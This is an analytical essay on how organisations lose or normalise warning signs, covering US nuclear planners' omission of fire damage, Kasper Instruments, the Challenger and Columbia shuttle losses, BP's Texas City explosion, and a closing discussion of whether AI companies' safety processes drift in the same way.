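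Leaving an effect out of a calculation amounts to estimating it at zero, which is often worse than a rough guess. Suppose, as an invented example, that each weapon has a 60% chance of destroying a target by blast, and the plan requires a 90% chance overall. Two weapons give 84% and three give about 94%, so the planner assigns three. Now suppose that fire also destroys a quarter of the targets that survive the blast. A target's chance of surviving each weapon then falls from 40% to 30%, and two weapons give 91%. If fire destroys half of the survivors, two weapons give 96%. Two weapons are enough in either case, so the planner could drop the third without knowing which figure is right.

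A careful planner could still defend counting fire damage as zero. Fire does little to a missile silo in open country, and someone who has to guarantee a target's destruction may reasonably be cautious and count only the effects they can rely on. The same omission becomes reckless when somebody uses the calculation to estimate how many people would die. During the crisis between India and Pakistan in May 2002, US officials wanted to warn both governments about the consequences of a nuclear war. The intelligence assessment they used put the dead at 12 million, and Eden notes that it counted blast effects but not deaths from mass fire. An omission that made some sense for attacking a bunker therefore made the war look less terrible than it would be for people in cities.

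### Why some physicists thought fire predictable

Eden describes two groups of researchers who studied fire at different scales. One group, which doubted that firestorms could be predicted, used a kind of percolation model. This follows a fire as it spreads from place to place, so the result depends on local details such as the gaps between buildings and the wind direction. Small errors in these details can greatly change the predicted fire.

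Brode and Postol started from the whole burning region. When thousands of fires start together over many square miles, it makes little difference whether one of them crosses a particular street. Their combined heat creates wind that largely overrides the local weather. On this view, the important inputs are the weapon's yield, the height of the explosion, the visibility and the amount of flammable material, all of which planners can estimate beforehand. Torrential rain could prevent a mass fire, but planners can also estimate how often it rains that hard.

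They also pointed out that blast predictions are less exact than the planners' confidence in them suggests. A 1990 guide written for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which ran the Pentagon's research on weapons effects, warned that the predicted range of a blast can be off by as much as 30% even in open terrain. Because area depends on the square of the range, the damaged area could then be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times what the planner expects. According to Eden, the range of fire is no more uncertain than the range of blast.

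That is a stronger claim than Postol made in 1986. For a one-megaton explosion, he put severe blast damage at three to four miles and drew a possible fire zone about 7.5 miles in radius, but he called the outer boundary highly speculative and stressed how uncertain the area was. He called for a better understanding of fire and did not suggest that anyone already had it. Brode's group did much of its work later, so understanding of the physics may have improved by then.

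Some defence specialists still disagree. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, write that efforts to build a reliable fire-prediction tool for military planning "were all judged failures". They also suggest that modern cities of concrete and steel may resist firestorms better than Hiroshima did, whereas Postol had argued that even sprawling, lightly built American suburbs could burn with comparable ferocity. But they think enough is known to estimate statistically how much fire would add to the overall destruction. So even on their view, planners who have reason not to rely on fire against a particular target have no reason to leave it out of an estimate of deaths.

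### How fire nearly entered the war plan

Brode began studying fire in the late 1970s, with money first from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and then from the Defense Nuclear Agency. In 1983 he and Richard Small reported that fire damage "can be predicted with useful consistency". Later that year a public controversy broke out over nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet. The controversy brought Brode's team more funding.

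By the early 1990s the team was working with the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the war planners. Together they predicted the combined damage from fire and blast for 50 sample targets, and then for 300. They also showed how to add fire to the existing Vulnerability Number system, so that planners could account for fire damage without changing their routine. Eden writes that the government came close to adopting the method in early 1991.

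It then dropped the project, at the end of 1991 according to Eden's earlier account and in 1992 according to her later one. The Cold War had ended, and the researchers could not convince senior officers that the change was necessary or feasible. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research. Burr quotes Colley explaining that "fire is gravy", something extra that makes everything worse but that nobody particularly needs to measure.

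Colley knew about fire and had a method for predicting it, although he doubted that the method worked. The frame affected what he thought a prediction would be for. Predicting fire helps planners use no more weapons than necessary and estimate how many people will die, but it adds little if their job is to make sure that a target is destroyed and their calculations already show that blast will do that. Interest in fire revived in the mid-1990s, but as of October 2004 the plan still did not include fire as a way of destroying targets. Frankel and colleagues wrote in 2015 that damage calculations had never included it.

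### Horror, politics or habit?

Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, and blamed ordinary government inertia instead. But Eden had argued against a conspiracy, as she pointed out in her reply, *Book Review on Fire* (Eden, 2005). Zimmerman's better point is that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed until the 1980s, so earlier planners had nothing to use. That is true, but Eden set out to explain why those calculations were missing. Brode, who was in a position to know, thinks early targeting plans might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast.

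In *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006) suspects that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would turn against nuclear weapons if it knew about mass fire. He cites Eden's statement that postwar planners did not want to think of nuclear weapons as incendiaries. But he also quotes General Curtis LeMay, who led the bombing of Japan and talked cheerfully about having "roasted" its cities. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006), Eden says that she found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military and no fear that the details of their calculations would get out. She concedes that she mostly studied people lower in the bureaucracy, and that research on senior Air Force officers might turn up more moral concern. The moral explanation also fits Colley poorly, since he called fire "gravy"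 and seems to have been comfortable with it.

Hughes also proposes the idea of momentum, in which an organisation that has invested in laboratories, skills and procedures keeps moving in the same direction until something pushes it hard enough. Hughes thinks this one idea could replace Eden's several, while Eden replies that the two accounts describe much the same thing. They differ more than that in how they explain lost warnings. Momentum explains why it was hard to change course in 1991, but it does little to explain which information an organisation will lose. With a frame built around the destruction of particular structures, we would expect an organisation to lose information about effects that spread over an area.

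The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that Eden had neglected presidents and their nuclear policies. Eden answers that presidential directives leave the military much freedom over the details, and that she saw no sign that the George H. W. Bush administration was responsible for the decision to drop fire damage. In 1960 a Secretary of Defense complained about the method and the planners kept it, which supports her answer. She accepts that a study tracing nuclear policy from the White House down to the calculations could still change her account.

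Gusterson's more serious objection is that Eden sided with Brode and Postol while the dispute over the physics was still going on. Many sociologists of science hold that a historian should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, without using the truth of a belief to explain why people held it, and Gusterson thought Eden had broken this rule. Eden says that she tried to stay neutral in the historical chapters, where both camps' views have social causes, and took a side only in the opening and closing ones. The two physicists had persuaded her because they reasoned from simple physics, worked at the right scale and got results that fitted the historical record. A colleague, David Dessler, had also told her that people can go on arguing about a question after the science has settled it. She admits that the physicists could be wrong.

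If Brode's team was wrong to think fire was predictable, Colley made a sound decision for a poor reason, and Eden loses her example of experts rejecting good evidence. The earlier part of her history would still hold, because so little research had been done by 1961 that planners could not have known whether fire was predictable. Gusterson also asked whether Brode's team had stretched a borrowed computer code beyond the conditions it was designed for, using adjustable "knobs" to make it fit. Eden had not looked into this when she wrote the book. Her preliminary enquiries suggested that researchers on weapons effects rely on such adjustments less than weapons designers do, which is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter.

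A simpler rival explanation, which the critics did not press, is that military planners leave out anything they can't measure well, whatever their bombing doctrine was in the 1930s. Frankel and colleagues say that planners left out fire because it was hard to quantify, and that they treated the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics, in the same way. A comparison with Britain would help to decide between the explanations, because the British came out of the war far more committed to incendiary bombing. If British planners went on to predict nuclear fire, doctrine mattered, but if they ignored it too, the difficulty of measuring fire is probably enough of an explanation. Eden asked historians about the British side but did not search the archives, and her enquiries with retired Russian generals produced no clear answer.

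### The same failure in a competitive market

Henderson and Clark found a similar failure among firms with rivals and customers, so secrecy and a lack of competitors may not fully explain why nuclear planners kept a faulty method for so long. They argue that a firm's communication channels and information filters come to mirror the parts of its product, as at the fan company. The firm copes well when someone improves a single part, but if a new design keeps roughly the same parts and changes how they affect one another, the engineers may not notice that anything important has changed, because they have stopped talking about those connections.

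Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. In early aligners the mask touched the wafer, which tended to damage both. Proximity aligners left a tiny gap between mask and wafer. The parts were much the same, but print quality now depended on how precisely the machine set and held the gap, and therefore on how the gap mechanism worked with the rest of the machine.

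Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of contact aligners, added a proximity setting to its machines in 1973. Its engineers treated this as a minor modification, and customers rarely used the setting. When some complained that it was inaccurate, Kasper blamed mistakes in the customers' processing, which had been a common cause of errors with contact machines. Canon later released a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's engineers judged it by the criteria they had developed for contact aligners and concluded that it was merely a copy of their own machine. Canon's aligner took over the market, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

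The Kasper case suggests that secrecy alone does not explain the mistake made by the nuclear planners Eden studied. Kasper's engineers had customer complaints, falling sales and a rival's machine to take apart, and they still explained the evidence away. Nuclear planners have had even less evidence to correct them, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison has limits, since a commercial failure is much less serious than a mistaken war plan, and Henderson and Clark chose an industry where they knew leading firms had repeatedly lost their position.

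## How do engineers come to read a warning as acceptable?

Kasper's engineers could blame their customers for poor results, but the engineers who looked after the space shuttle's booster rockets measured the damage themselves. After almost every flight, ships recovered the two boosters from the sea, and engineers took them apart and examined the rubber seals in the joints. They had not expected heat to reach these seals, but by January 1986 they had found signs of it on 14 of 24 flights, and each time NASA had kept launching. On 28 January, a joint in the right-hand booster of the shuttle Challenger failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

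The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) blamed managers who had come to accept growing damage and had not responded to warnings from their own staff. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the Commission's archive of more than 200,000 documents and concluded that the managers had believed the shuttle was safe and had good reasons for that belief by their own standards.

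### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Crews put the stack together at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between the cases field joints. A similar joint held the nozzle. Two thin rubber O-rings ran round each joint behind a layer of heat-resistant putty. At ignition, rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap to seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap instead.

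In 1977 Thiokol filled a test case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the pressure would squeeze it shut. As it opened, the metal pressed less tightly on the rings just when they had to seal. The engineers doubted that this would cause serious trouble and planned no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed, and in October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the second of which called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

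In February 1979 Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers to ask for their views. Staff at one of them, Precision Rubber Products, thought that NASA required more of the ring than its makers had intended, and suggested considering a different type of seal. There is no record that anyone told Thiokol about the visit.

By 1982 more tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. That December they changed the joint's official classification from 1R (R for redundancy) to 1, meaning that the failure of a single seal could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983 headquarters granted a waiver. At GM a form had passed on a mistaken belief, but NASA's managers went on believing in the backup even after Marshall had corrected the form. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager who approved the waiver,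 told the Commission that he had expected two working seals except when the parts happened to fit together unusually badly. L. Michael Weeks, who signed it at headquarters, remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

### How the limit moved

| Flight | What engineers found | What happened before the next launches |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The reviews before the next flight did not discuss it; Thiokol later blamed holes in the putty |
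| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring | Managers accepted the risk because the exposure was short and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |
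| 61-A, October 1985 | Hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints | The top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |

Thiokol's calculation after flight 41-B was reasonable but narrow. A hole in the putty let through a thin jet of hot gas, which eroded the ring only until gas had filled the small space in front of the ring. The erosion therefore had a limit, which Thiokol put at 0.090 inches. This was about 5% less than the damage a ring had survived in the laboratory, and later tests raised the survivable figure to 0.125 inches. But both organisations had originally expected no erosion. They now expected some, and asked only whether it would stay below the limit. Vaughan calls this kind of step the normalisation of deviance. The people involved did not see it as lowering their standards, because they had replaced a vague expectation with a measured number.

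On flight 51-B, the nozzle joint's ring lost nearly twice as much material as the calculated maximum, and more than any ring had survived losing in the laboratory. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that the limit applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one never had. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air. Mulloy's team concluded that at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to 200 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, they should have doubted it for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that technicians were already testing the field joints at 200 psi.

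The stronger test also made joint damage more common, because air that blows through putty leaves holes that let in jets of hot gas. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% at a test pressure of 50 psi to 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, told the Commission that the company had realised this. Thiokol preferred some erosion to the chance of launching with a ring that could not seal, which was defensible for anyone who trusted the erosion limit.

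In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle in response to 51-B, then waived it for six consecutive flights. That December, Russell proposed closing the problem in NASA's records, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy later said that closing it was a mistake.

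The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn makes the next seem less dangerous. Twenty-four safe flights are only weak evidence that a joint is safe. If the joint had a 1-in-25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the first 24 flights would still all return safely about 38% of the time. But the damaged rings were evidence that the joint was dangerous.

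### Why it seemed reasonable at the time

Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". But in the archives she came to think that the Commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used, and therefore how they made decisions.

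Vaughan's explanation, summarised in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), begins with the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. Before every launch they had to certify each part as an "acceptable risk". Nobody had flown a reusable spacecraft like this before, so they expected every flight to cause damage that needed repair. When they found a damaged ring, they first treated it as an increased risk, then looked for the cause, ran tests and corrected what they could. Several clean flights would follow before another ring burned, apparently for a different reason. Each time they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted, and the difference was small.

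The wider organisation reinforced this. Engineers had inherited from the Apollo moon programme a belief in rigorous, quantitative argument. NASA had also told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often, so delays were expensive. Because NASA now relied heavily on contractors, it had built up a huge number of procedures to coordinate them, and following these exactly reassured people that their conclusions were right. Vaughan thinks the pressure to launch affected engineers as well as managers, mostly before they consciously weighed the trade-offs.

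The flight records support this account better for the early years than for 1985. Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. That was true of the first nine flights, only two of which had any recorded heat damage to the O-rings. But 12 of the next 15 did. Only six of those 15 had damage in the field joints, where a leak was most dangerous, which is closer to the mixed picture she describes. Vaughan could reply that by 1985 damage had become so common that people saw it as routine. That may be right, but a theory in which both rare and constant damage reassure people is hard to disprove.

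Ray's memos also pose a problem for Vaughan's account. He was a Marshall engineer working on this joint, he objected from the beginning, and he was still disputing Thiokol's measurements of the gap in 1984. She accepts that a group can share a working definition of risk while its members go on arguing. If so, the definition matters less as a shared belief than as the default position, which stood unless someone could overturn it.

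### Why the people above them did not step in

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, even when no one is hiding it. NASA had tried to prevent this with the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings before each launch. Contractors certified their own parts, and their conclusions went up through Marshall and the shuttle programme office in Houston to headquarters. At each stage, people from outside the work group questioned the analysis aggressively.

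The Space Shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could not study the engineering behind each of them, so they depended on briefings from the people whose work they were reviewing. They could find gaps in the analysis they were shown, but could hardly catch a mistaken assumption that nobody had mentioned.

The O-rings on flight 51-C had been at 53°F, the coldest so far, and Thiokol stated in its analysis that the low temperature had made hot gas more likely to pass the primary O-ring. Mulloy took an 18-page version of the analysis to a review at Marshall. By the time it reached headquarters on 21 February 1985, it was a single page that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Freudenburg calculated how knowledge fades along a chain of command by assuming a small loss at every link. Here most of the loss occurred at one link, when someone shortened a document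 for busy people.

Launch constraints were supposed to be reported to the programme office in Houston, but neither its manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official responsible for the launch, knew about this one. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a new design. He said this after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced his answer.

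Structural secrecy does not explain everything, because headquarters did eventually hear about the problem. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials there a detailed history of the erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", urged faster work on a solution and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing contained enough information to require a correction before the next flight, but the officials accepted the expert judgement that the problem was tolerable.

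### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold would harden the rubber seals and slow their response. The delay mattered because the joint opened within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had told Marshall the previous August that the secondary ring would seal if it had to take over in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. The ring was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance after that.

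Boisjoly told the Commission that someone then asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness", and that after the flight at 53°F he had seen grease as black as coal between the rings. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had also leaked, at 75°F. In Thiokol's bench tests, rubber at 50°F had failed to spring back within ten minutes, but Mulloy could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint.

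Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F because no shuttle had flown with colder O-rings. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He did not deny asking whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April.

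Thiokol's staff had better evidence than they presented. They and NASA's managers compared only the flights with ring damage, at temperatures ranging from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

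That count covers only damage to field joints. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the warmer flights also had damage, and the probability of such a pattern arising by chance rises to about 9%. This helps explain why people who had seen burned rings in all weathers did not think of cold as the cause. The stronger leak test also complicates the comparison, because all four cold flights came after technicians had started using 200 psi in the field joints. But among the 15 flights at that pressure, field joints had damage on all four cold flights and on only two of the 11 warm ones, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Vaughan's claim that the data "conclusively proved" the link with cold is too strong for so few flights, but the data gave ample reason to wait for a warmer day.

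Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended a launch.

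Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the motor would not work, and they failed. They could hardly have succeeded. A one-in-five chance of the joint failing in the cold would make a launch reckless, but the joint would still probably hold, so nobody could prove that it would fail.

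Vaughan argues that people applied their usual standard of argument to an unusual case. Strict demands for data protect the crew when somebody wants to launch, but they work against safety when specialists want to stop a launch in conditions that nobody has experienced. NASA would have done better to accept the instincts of those who knew the joint best. Thiokol's hurried charts also contained errors, which made the engineers look careless to people who valued rigour.

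Holding the meeting by telephone made things worse. While Thiokol's managers talked in private, the people in Alabama and Florida could not hear that engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that the people there expected a cancellation. When the call resumed, Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked for further comments, and nobody spoke.

At about 11.30 that night Mulloy spoke to Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston. He warned that the booster recovery ships were struggling in rough seas and that NASA might lose some parachutes, but he did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He later told the Commission that it had been an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it.

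### Did managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

Vaughan uses the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who weighs the benefits of breaking a rule against the likely penalty, and breaks it if the benefits are greater. Many people explained Challenger this way. The strongest support for this explanation comes from what managers did when a problem threatened a launch. Headquarters signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a flight, and Aldrich and another official said its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, although Weeks denied it. Mulloy waived his own constraint six times. Boisjoly felt on the evening before the launch that managers were under great pressure to go ahead. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, had come to believe months earlier that the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, but admitted that he had not told "the right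 people".

Other facts fit the theory poorly. Mulloy had created the constraint himself, and after 51-C he had demanded a full history of every damaged ring, which someone trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor. Engineers had helped write the justifications for earlier flights, and even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the telephone call expecting more damage, but not a disaster. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have had reason to fear losing a shuttle, which would delay the programme far more than a few days of cold weather.

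Vaughan also maintains that nobody broke any rules, and that the Commission mistook normal NASA procedure for violations. This is harder to accept, because the Commission cites a written requirement to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and the office never heard about this one. The omission may have been an oversight, since Mulloy seems to have regarded the constraint as a reminder to discuss the problem at each review. But Vaughan's main argument does not depend on this claim, because an organisation can break a rule without anyone deliberately doing wrong.

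*Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's history, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These accusations are very different, because managers who knew they were likely to lose a crew would have been taking a calculated risk. Vaughan's account explains why managers might not have known when they should have.

The evidence supports something close to Vaughan's view, except that people at Thiokol and NASA did knowingly trade some safety for the schedule. Thiokol described the damage after 51-C as "not desirable but is acceptable", which shows that it had recognised the danger. Engineers make such trades every day. The mistake here was to underestimate the risk, and the schedule probably influenced that estimate because it determined which conclusions needed proof.

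### Columbia and the foam

NASA lost a second shuttle crew in 2003. The warning sign this time was insulating foam, which often broke off the shuttle's large fuel tank during launch and hit the spacecraft. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks on their heat-resistant tiles. Foam strikes worried engineers on the early flights. But according to the board that investigated the accident, staff came to see them as a maintenance matter because the shuttles kept landing safely and technicians could repair the tiles.

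In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the left bipod ramp, a part of the shuttle's external tank, and hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from this ramp as an in-flight anomaly, which somebody had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and they let its deadline slip until after Columbia's mission. The presentation that justified continuing to fly stated that the probability of losing foam was no higher than on previous flights. The Columbia accident investigation board remarked that the presentation could equally have stated that the probability was just as high.

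Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 81.7 seconds later foam from the same ramp broke away and struck the left wing. According to the board's account, reprinted by the news site Spaceflight Now, engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The head of their group, Bob Page, asked a manager, Wayne Hale, to obtain images of the wing in orbit, which meant asking the military. It was the first of three such requests, and NASA's managers ultimately declined to seek the images. Rodney Rocha, the chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, asked by e-mail whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but never received an answer.

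Without images, analysts had to estimate the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. Its makers had calibrated it with small projectiles and considered it suitable for debris of about three cubic inches. One estimate put the foam at 20 by 16 by 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches), 640 times that volume. Crater predicted that the foam would have penetrated deeper than the tile's full thickness. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and partly because it did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. They had no tests to show that the model would also overestimate damage from debris hundreds of times larger.

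They treated the wing's leading edge similarly. It was made of a carbon material rather than tile, and the analysts had a similar model for it, calibrated with ice. According to the model, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one possible path gave an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would hold. Some were uncomfortable with this, but they did no further analysis of the leading edge. The foam had made a hole there, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board later found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for assessing such damage.

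### How Columbia differed from Challenger

In both the Challenger and Columbia cases, people settled an uncertainty in favour of what the organisation already believed. On the eve of Challenger's launch, managers rejected a strong intuition because the engineers who held it had no numbers to support it. Columbia's engineers had alarming numbers, but used their judgement to explain them away. Neither insisting on data nor trusting experts would therefore be enough by itself to prevent both mistakes.

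NASA also had much more opportunity to find the damage in 2003. Nobody could look at Challenger's O-rings during the launch, and the argument about them took one evening. Columbia was in orbit for more than two weeks, and a photograph might have shown the damage. The board counted at least eight missed opportunities, in addition to the three requests for images.

One reason managers did not pursue the matter was that they doubted they could act on the answer. On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight", since she thought they could do little about any damage. Nuclear planners had seen little point in studying fire because they assumed that nobody could predict it. Similarly, managers who assumed that nobody could repair the damage had little reason to ask for a photograph of it. But they had not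 yet investigated whether a repair or a rescue was possible, and seeing a hole in the wing would have given them far more reason to do so.

Ham was more interested in whether NASA had been justified in flying after the earlier foam losses. If it had not, the next mission would have to wait, which would delay part of the International Space Station. This is good evidence that the schedule influenced what managers paid attention to. It fits both explanations of Challenger, because a calculating manager and one who sincerely believed that foam was harmless would both worry about the next launch.

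The board concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam, and it drew explicit parallels with Challenger. We should not treat this as independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The account of the image requests and the misuse of Crater is better support, because it rests on logs, e-mails and transcripts that anyone can interpret without her theory.

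### Does the idea carry over to AI companies?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are drifting in the same way. They compare these companies with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear industry before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

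They see four similarities. Competition encourages companies to view safety tests as delays. Each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve. Safety researchers, product teams and senior managers work apart from each other, so a worrying result may not reach the people who decide on a release. And the companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did a lot of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. A company could therefore complete every step of its safety process and still become less safe.

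The argument rests on analogy and public records, such as published policies and the statements of researchers who resigned. Barkett and colleagues did not study work inside the companies, and they describe their contribution as conceptual. They concede that the same records are consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". The public account of Challenger had led Vaughan to expect misconduct, and she changed her mind only after reading the internal documents. Outsiders who judge AI companies by their public statements could likewise be too harsh or too lenient.

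The analogy is also weaker in places than the paper suggests. Barkett and colleagues write that pressure to launch had gradually reversed the burden of proof at NASA, so that people who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, and that this changed on the evening before the launch. If they were right, the reversal was a sudden response to an inconvenient warning, and an observer looking for a slow trend would have missed it.

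Another difficulty is that people can only normalise a deviation if they had an earlier expectation to deviate from. Thiokol expected no heat on the O-rings, and engineers could measure departures from that. AI companies often have no settled expectation of how a new model should behave, and they write many of the standards themselves. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because common practice becomes the standard. The lack of a settled expectation also makes the theory harder to test. The clearest evidence would be records of a company's staff accepting a little, and then more, of a specific behaviour they had once ruled out.

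The paper proposes a test that uses public documents. Researchers could compare successive versions of the companies' safety policies and note when each policy became stricter or looser. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but competitors' moves if normalisation is occurring. The test would be worth doing, although these explanations will sometimes be hard to separate. A rival's new model can bring both competitive pressure and new information about what such systems do.

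OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company later wrote that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An outsider can't tell from a missed sign alone whether staff had gradually learned to accept such signs or simply made a mistake. Vaughan could distinguish the two at NASA because she had nine years of records showing how the same people had classified each damaged ring.

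## Can good results on one measure hide a danger that it does not capture?

NASA's engineers had measured the seals that eventually failed, but managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt, which gave them little information about the risk of an explosion. In July 2004 the site reported its best injury rate ever. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

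According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The control room's gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. At 1.04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet while the display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed to sound. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour caught fire, probably when a diesel truck idling nearby backfired. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum that fed the stack.

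Anyone who trusted the gauge would not have known that the tower was nearly full. BP's senior managers made much the same mistake about the refinery as a whole.

### Why a low injury rate is weak evidence against explosions

Specialists distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one person, from process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. After the accident, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had greatly improved personal safety and had wrongly taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

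BP's inference had some basis, since a workforce that takes care with ladders might also take care with valves. But explosions, unlike minor injuries, are too rare to produce a useful rate. Suppose, to invent an example, that a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 minor injuries a year, or one per 100 workers, and a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. A campaign about ladders and seat belts halves the injuries, while neglected maintenance raises the chance of an explosion to 5%. The injury rate falls to 0.5 per 100 workers, and in 95 years out of 100 there is no explosion to reveal the increased danger. But the expected number of deaths from explosions has risen from 0.15 a year to 0.75.

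BP's version of the rate also counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, in which safety made up 10% of the bonus and cost targets made up 50%.

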